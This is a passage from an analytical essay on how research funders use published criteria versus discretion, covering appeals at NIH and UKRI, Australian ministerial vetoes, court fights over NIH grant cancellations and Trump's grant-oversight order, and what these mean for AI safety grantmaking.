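| Long, flexible funding for chosen people | Not measured | Probably | Yes, by citations |

The evidence for written rules is mostly about favouritism, while the evidence for discretion is mostly about novelty and results. Defenders of rubrics can cite the study of Swedish fellowships, and defenders of hits-based giving can cite the study of Howard Hughes investigators. The two studies are compatible, which helps explain why the two sides so rarely persuade each other.

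Even the findings on fairness don't quite cover heterodox researchers. Experimenters have varied a candidate's sex or fame, and statisticians have looked at personal ties. A reviewer could be fair in all these respects and still think that agent foundations is a waste of money. A rule against favouring friends protects a heterodox researcher from being disadvantaged as a stranger, but it doesn't change the reviewer's opinion of her ideas. Only a criterion that explicitly rewards unusual approaches, or a grantmaker who shares her view, could offset that opinion.

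Whether criteria improve results is the least settled of the three questions. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes, in its background section, a review that concluded that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". This is evidence against expert judgement in general, whether or not reviewers use a rubric.

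MATS can partly check its selection criteria, because mentors rate its fellows after working with them. Scores on a standardised coding test predicted who got into the programme in three cohorts, but MATS (2026) found that they had practically no correlation with mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because applicants with poor scores got in only if they were impressive in other ways, which would hide some of the test's value. Still, the test was the sort of objective, easily defended measure that rubrics tend to include. All the information in the applications together explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

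MATS has also moved from letting each group of mentors review its own applicants towards a central review. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports no clear improvement after MATS partly introduced central review, though the paper's figures are slightly more favourable. Mentors rated 33 and 25 percent of fellows at least 8 out of 10 in the last two cohorts before the change, and 40 percent in the first cohort after it. With about 75 to 105 rated fellows in each cohort, the difference could be due to chance, and the mentors were rating people they had helped to choose.

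## Appeals and lawsuits against public research funders

Public research funders usually publish their criteria, and some also show rejected applicants the reviewers' comments and let them appeal. None of the AI safety calls discussed earlier promised comments or an appeal. If a published standard is valuable because people can invoke it against the funder, we would expect some applicants to public funders to have done so successfully.

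### What applicants can appeal

NIH's *2.4.2 Appeals of Initial Scientific Review* lets an applicant challenge the reviewers' assessment on four grounds: bias, a conflict of interest, a lack of suitable expertise among the reviewers, or a factual error that could have substantially changed the result. She can't appeal solely because she disagrees with the reviewers about the science.

This rules out an unorthodox researcher's most natural complaint, that the reviewers were wrong about her idea. She would probably have the best chance if she appealed on the ground about expertise. If everyone who read her theorem about idealised agents was a specialist in testing language models, she could argue that none of them was competent to judge it. But in a small field, the competent reviewers may be her co-authors, who would have a conflict of interest.

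Even a valid appeal achieves little. The applicant's university must support it, and if NIH staff disagree with it, an advisory council decides. The council can recommend a new review of the unchanged application or deny the appeal. It can deny an appeal even when the reviewers clearly made a mistake, if it thinks the mistake didn't affect the outcome. According to an archived page from NIAID, the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, the institute's council rarely overturned reviewers' results.

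The NIH won't review a revised version of an application while an appeal is pending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one appeal in five leads to a new review, and that a quarter of those reviews lead to funding. An appeal then has a 5 percent chance of producing a grant. If a revised application has a 20 percent chance, the applicant should revise rather than appeal.

The NIH also excludes its final funding decisions from this process, and any application that responds to a "request for applications", its name for a call on a specified topic. Most of the AI safety calls are of this type. If Coefficient Giving copied the NIH's appeal policy, applicants to its technical call couldn't use it.

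UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, allows even less. Its funding decisions are "final and cannot be appealed", according to UKRI's *Make a complaint*. An applicant can complain that UKRI didn't follow its own procedures. If she is unhappy with the answer, a senior employee who wasn't involved earlier may review the complaint, and after that she can go to an ombudsman through her member of parliament. She can't use any of these steps to reopen a scientific judgement.

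UKRI's *How we make decisions* explains that when a competition uses outside experts, applicants can respond to the experts' reviews, and the panel reads both the reviews and the response before scoring the application. Research Ireland's *Appeals of Funding Decisions Policy* (2025) treats such a response as a partial substitute for an appeal. Its applicants can always appeal over a procedural error, but they can appeal over a factual inaccuracy only if the programme gave them no chance to respond to reviewers.

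This arrangement is sensible because mistakes are much easier to correct before a funder has committed its money. Many disagreements in the TASTE experiment arose because someone had misread a proposal or didn't know an earlier paper, and an applicant could often clear that up in a page.

### Australian ministers' vetoes

The Australian Research Council (ARC) funds research outside medicine. Until 2024 it could only recommend grants, and a minister could approve or refuse each one. Before the minister decided, experts assessed applications against published criteria, applicants could respond, and a committee ranked the applications. Of the applications for grants starting in 2023 and 2024, 17.7 percent succeeded.

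In 2017–18 Australia's education minister, Simon Birmingham, refused funding for 11 humanities projects worth A$4.2 million. They included three proposals from early-career researchers, according to Research Professional News' *Minister's refusal of ARC grants sparks social media fury* (2018). Birmingham kept the refusals secret, but they came out on October 25, 2018, when Senator Kim Carr questioned Australian Research Council (ARC) officials at a Senate hearing (Norton, 2018).

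The University of New South Wales (UNSW) had proposed three of the projects. UNSW (2018) protested that the minister's decision was "unjustified and unexplained", though it accepted that he had the power to refuse them. Cabinet ministers replied that the projects would have wasted taxpayers' money (Times Higher Education, *Australian ministers claim public support for vetoing research*, 2018).

The university could make this complaint because the ARC had formally recommended the 11 projects. Otherwise, they would have looked like any other rejected applications. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is a project that Coefficient's staff would recommend but Good Ventures won't fund. Outsiders can't count these projects, and senators can't summon Dustin Moskovitz to answer questions about them.

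The new education minister, Dan Tehan, responded to the scandal within days by announcing a new criterion that would require applicants to show how their research served the national interest. In December 2021 an acting minister, Stuart Robert, refused six more projects, saying they did not demonstrate value for money or "contribute to the national interest".

| Minister | Years | Projects refused | Reported reason |
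|---|---|---|---|
| Brendan Nelson | 2005, 2006 | 10 | Poor value for money |
| Simon Birmingham | 2017, 2018 | 11 | Poor value for money |
| Dan Tehan | 2020 | 5 | National security |
| Stuart Robert | 2021 | 6 | Poor value for money and no contribution to the national interest |

The total of 32 comes from Times Higher Education's *Australian Research Council reforms pass parliament* (2024), and Nelson's 10 is that total minus the others.

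Robert's vetoes show how a written criterion can give a funder more power. Birmingham had looked arbitrary because he gave no reason at the time, whereas Robert could cite a published test. The ARC had already considered national benefit and value for money before it recommended the projects, but nobody could show that Robert had misapplied the test, because "national interest" can mean almost anything.

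But his explanation didn't satisfy researchers. Two members of the ARC's expert college resigned, and the presidents of Australia's five learned academies protested jointly. A Senate committee unanimously recommended a review of the ARC, and the reviewers concluded that a board should approve most grants. *Australian Research Council Amendment (Review Response) Bill 2023*, a briefing for parliament by Prior and Brennan, describes the resulting law, which took effect on July 1, 2024.

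The minister still approves grants in three programmes, including the large Centres of Excellence, and can block any project for reasons of security, defence or international relations. Australian Greens senators objected that "international relations" left room for political interference. Prior and Brennan also thought the minister's discretion was arguably still wide. But a minister who uses it must now present a statement to both houses of parliament, so the next veto should become public without anyone having to ask about it.

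Researchers won a better procedure nearly six years after Carr's question, with help from universities, the academies, a Senate inquiry and a change of government. The law applies only to future grants, so it did not help the 32 projects.

### The termination of NIH grants

In February 2025 the NIH began to cancel grants that researchers were already spending, whereas Australian ministers had refused grants before they started. After executive orders from President Trump, the NIH issued internal guidance that it would no longer fund research related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), gender identity or COVID-19. Existing regulations allowed it to end a grant if the recipient broke the terms, for cause, or with the recipient's consent, according to CSPI's *NIH Grants Termination*. CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, provided some of the plaintiffs' lawyers, so its account is partisan,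 but its timeline matches the court records.

Two groups sued in April 2025, one made up of 16 states and the other including individual researchers, a union and the American Public Health Association. The government later valued the disputed grants at $783 million.

Judge William Young ruled for both groups in June. He found the cancellations "arbitrary and capricious", the phrase in US administrative law for a decision without a reasoned basis. He thought the NIH had stated conclusions without giving reasons, and had ignored how much researchers and the public relied on the grants. He also objected that it had never defined DEI. SCOTUSblog reports that Young accepted that a new administration may make changes, "even unpopular or unwise changes". He ruled on how the NIH had justified its priorities, not on whether they were good.

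These objections closely match two of the five conditions for binding criteria: the criteria are specific, and the funder discloses its reasons. But judges disagree about how specific an agency has to be. Justice Brett Kavanaugh later wrote that no rule requires agencies to define every term in their internal documents.

The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend Young's judgment, and on August 21, 2025 the Court did so in part. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Assn* (2025), five justices held that Young probably had no authority over the cancellations. The government's obligation to pay comes from its grant agreements, so researchers who want their money probably have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract cases against the government. A different majority of five left in place Young's decision to strike down the guidance.

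Only Justice Amy Coney Barrett belonged to both majorities. The other eight justices thought the two claims belonged in the same court, though they disagreed about which. Barrett reasoned that striking down the guidance stops the NIH from using it again but doesn't revive grants already cancelled under it. So a researcher could prove that the NIH had used an unlawful standard against her and still need a second lawsuit, perhaps after the first had finished, to recover any money.

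People whose applications had stalled did better. On December 29, 2025, the NIH settled that part of the dispute in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order* (2025), agreeing to review a list of applications through its ordinary scientific process, by fixed dates, without applying the disputed guidance. That day it approved 499 of 528 renewals in the states' case and 135 of 146 in the other, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The combined approval rate was 94 percent, but a high rate is normal for these "non-competing" renewals, which are the next instalments of grants researchers had already won. Still, several hundred projects got their money because the plaintiffs could cite a process the NIH was supposed to follow.

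The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the government's appeal in the rest of the dispute on January 6, 2026, and doesn't appear to have ruled yet. The government argued that choosing research priorities is a matter for the agency's discretion and that newer guidance had made the case moot. Law360's *American Public Health Association, et al v. National Institutes of Health* reports that the judges seemed to doubt the claim of mootness. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a separate case about cancelled grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*.

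Courts have continued to treat the legality of a funding policy separately from the payment of grants. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) describes an August ruling that blocked a freeze on thousands of environmental and infrastructure grants. The court said it couldn't force agencies to pay the grants out.

Researchers have brought a new class action against the NIH. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in September, alleges that the agency has cancelled more than 4,000 projects and now screens grants and applications for 235 terms, including "equity", "diverse" and "climate change". One plaintiff, the surgeon Arghavan Salles, has studied gender equity and sexual harassment for over 15 years. She says she had to describe that work in a new application without using the words "gender", "equity" or "sexual".

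The plaintiffs' allegations have not yet been proved or disproved in court. If they are true, the NIH has a precise list that it can apply to every proposal in seconds, and it has used that list without disclosing it publicly. Specific criteria don't protect applicants who can't see them, but they still change what applicants write once they hear about them.

Officials may also avoid writing a policy down because a written one is easier to challenge. In September 2026 the First Circuit suggested that the administration had done this when it closed federal programmes without first issuing written guidance, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Hints Trump Admin Sought To Skirt Review Of Cuts*. The case wasn't about research grants, and the court raised this as a suspicion, not a finding. But if the judges are right, the officials thought that written standards would constrain them. Moskovitz made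 a similar choice when he decided to be "less legible", though he feared arguments rather than lawsuits.

### The executive order on grant oversight

A funder that loses a dispute over its standard can replace that standard. On August 7, 2025, two weeks before the Supreme Court's ruling, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. It requires senior political appointees at each agency to review funding calls and discretionary grants, which are grants whose recipients the agency chooses. Where relevant, a grant must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Agencies may keep using peer review, but only as advice, and appointees must not routinely defer to it.

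Trump also ordered changes to the standard terms of federal grants so that an agency could end a grant that no longer served its priorities or the national interest. The changes would make it harder for future recipients to argue that the NIH's regulations allowed it to end grants only in a few circumstances.

The order is public, so it meets the condition that a funder publish its criteria beforehand, at least for later applicants. But it also weakens applicants' legal position. Before the order, a researcher whose proposal scored well but was rejected over a political objection could argue that the agency had departed from its normal process. The order makes such objections part of that process. She also can't be sure what she needs to show, because the president's priorities can change at any time.

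Some of the order's other criteria would appeal to critics of AI safety funding. Under the order, agencies should prefer institutions with lower overhead costs, all else being equal. They should also spread grants among a broad range of recipients instead of "repeat players", and value rigorous, reproducible work over an institution's prestige. An unknown theorist at a minor university could cite these criteria in her favour, but an appointee could still reject her for other reasons. Like most executive orders, this one gives her no right to enforce it in court. The order also covers the National Science Foundation, so it can affect federal grants for AI safety.

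In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the administration couldn't use a shift in policy to rewrite the terms of grants it had already awarded, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. In November she refused to suspend a judgment that the president's current priorities don't by themselves justify ending such grants. These rulings protect people who already have a grant, but a funder can still change the standard before someone applies, because an applicant has no agreed terms yet.

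### Pathways to Impact

British researchers spent a decade contesting a criterion rather than particular decisions. From 2009 the UK's research councils, which later became part of UKRI, required most applicants to submit an impact plan, soon renamed "Pathways to Impact". Applicants had up to two pages to describe who outside their field might benefit from the research and what they would do to make that more likely. The government wanted evidence that public spending on science helped the economy and society, and a 2006 report by Peter Warry had urged the councils to do more about it.

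Many scientists objected that nobody can foresee the uses of basic research. They feared the requirement would favour applied projects and reward applicants who confidently made up future impacts. In February 2009 a group of academics, including the Nobel-winning chemist Harry Kroto, published a letter in *Times Higher Education* calling for a "modest revolt". They urged reviewers to ignore the impact plans and judge only what they were competent to judge.

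The councils replied that they were asking applicants only to think about how impact might come about, not to predict it, and that scientific excellence still came first. The distinction is fair, since a mathematician can say which engineers she will send her theorem to without knowing who will use it in 2040. But when Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed academics in Britain and Australia, many admitted that people exaggerated or invented the impacts in these statements.

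UKRI dropped the requirement for applications from March 2020, but this was only a partial win for the critics. UKRI said that impact had become a normal part of research planning and that applicants should now discuss it in the main case for their project, and ministers presented the change as a cut in bureaucracy. Panels could still consider impact, but applicants no longer had to address it in a separate section. Applicants with no obvious route to impact had less need to invent one, but they also had a less definite idea of what the panel wanted.

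Some reviewers publicly refused to take the criterion seriously, which is the most interesting part for AI safety. A criterion works only if the people who score proposals apply it seriously. Funders of AI safety research also depend on outside experts, many of whom have strong opinions about which theories of impact make sense. If enough of them thought a criterion was silly, they could quietly give every proposal the same score on it. The phrase was still in use in 2025, when the Alignment Project asked applicants to outline their "pathways for impact".

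### Legal duties of public and private funders

The Alignment Project's applicants have better legal protection than most people who apply for AI safety grants. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so applicants can seek judicial review of its decisions, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. English courts expect a public body to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. The Institute's statement that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work could therefore matter in court.

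The case would still be hard to win. The applicant must bring her claim promptly, and within three months at the latest. She would need evidence that a reviewer marked her proposal down for being theoretical, and the Institute could respond by citing the clause that lets each funder in the coalition use its own criteria. If she won, the court would normally tell the Institute to decide again, much as an NIH council can order a new review. The legal costs could easily exceed the smallest grants, which were £50,000. No rejected AI safety applicant seems to have brought such a claim.

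The Freedom of Information Act is cheaper to use. Anyone can ask the Institute for information it holds, and it normally has 20 working days to reply. It can withhold some material, such as personal data, confidential information and advice that officials wouldn't give frankly if they expected it to become public. An applicant can separately ask for her own personal data, which may include what reviewers wrote about her.

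A requester could also ask how many of the 800 applications were theoretical, a number the Institute's announcement left out. But the Institute doesn't have to create information, so it could refuse if nobody had sorted the applications that way. Departments can also refuse requests that would take more than 24 hours of work, and checking all 800 applications at two minutes each would take about 27 hours.

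Requests for reviewers' scores can lead to long disputes. In *United Kingdom Research & Innovation v The Information Commissioner*, Church (2026) ruled in April on appeals about two requests for the scores, feedback and correspondence from UKRI's mid-term reviews of doctoral training centres. The case had been before the tribunal since 2024, and an applicant who needs the scores for a judicial review can't wait that long.

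Not every public funder has these duties. Parliament excluded the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a partner in the joint call on multi-agent safety, from the Freedom of Information Act.

A private foundation generally doesn't have to give a rejected applicant its files or its reasons, and a court generally won't review whether it weighed her proposal rationally. US private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, but not the proposals they rejected. A grantee is in a stronger position, because a signed grant agreement may be an enforceable contract. But the foundation usually drafts the agreement and can include a right to stop paying.

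Private funders' criteria therefore have to constrain them in other ways, such as through reputation. Reputation matters much more to a fund seeking donors than to one already backed by a billionaire.

Other funders can also act on a published standard. When Open Philanthropy marked new moonshots for aligning superintelligence with a dagger, other donors could see which projects were likely to need their help. Such donors can correct for the largest funder's choices only if they disagree with it and have enough money to make a difference.

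Criteria probably have most of their effect through staff. A grantmaker who wants to fund a strange proposal can show her director that it meets the published standard, and new employees learn the job partly by reading that standard. Staff and reviewers at the Australian Research Council followed their criteria for years, while ministers vetoed very few of the grants they recommended. But staff who follow the criteria can't protect a project from the person who controls the money, as the Australian vetoes and Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 showed.

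A foundation could voluntarily adopt the NIH's grounds for appeal. If 5 percent of 740 rejected applicants appealed and each appeal took three hours, the appeals would take 111 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. The foundation could reduce that time by letting shortlisted applicants respond to reviewers first, as UKRI does. It could also abolish the appeals process the following year, and no applicant could sue it for doing so.
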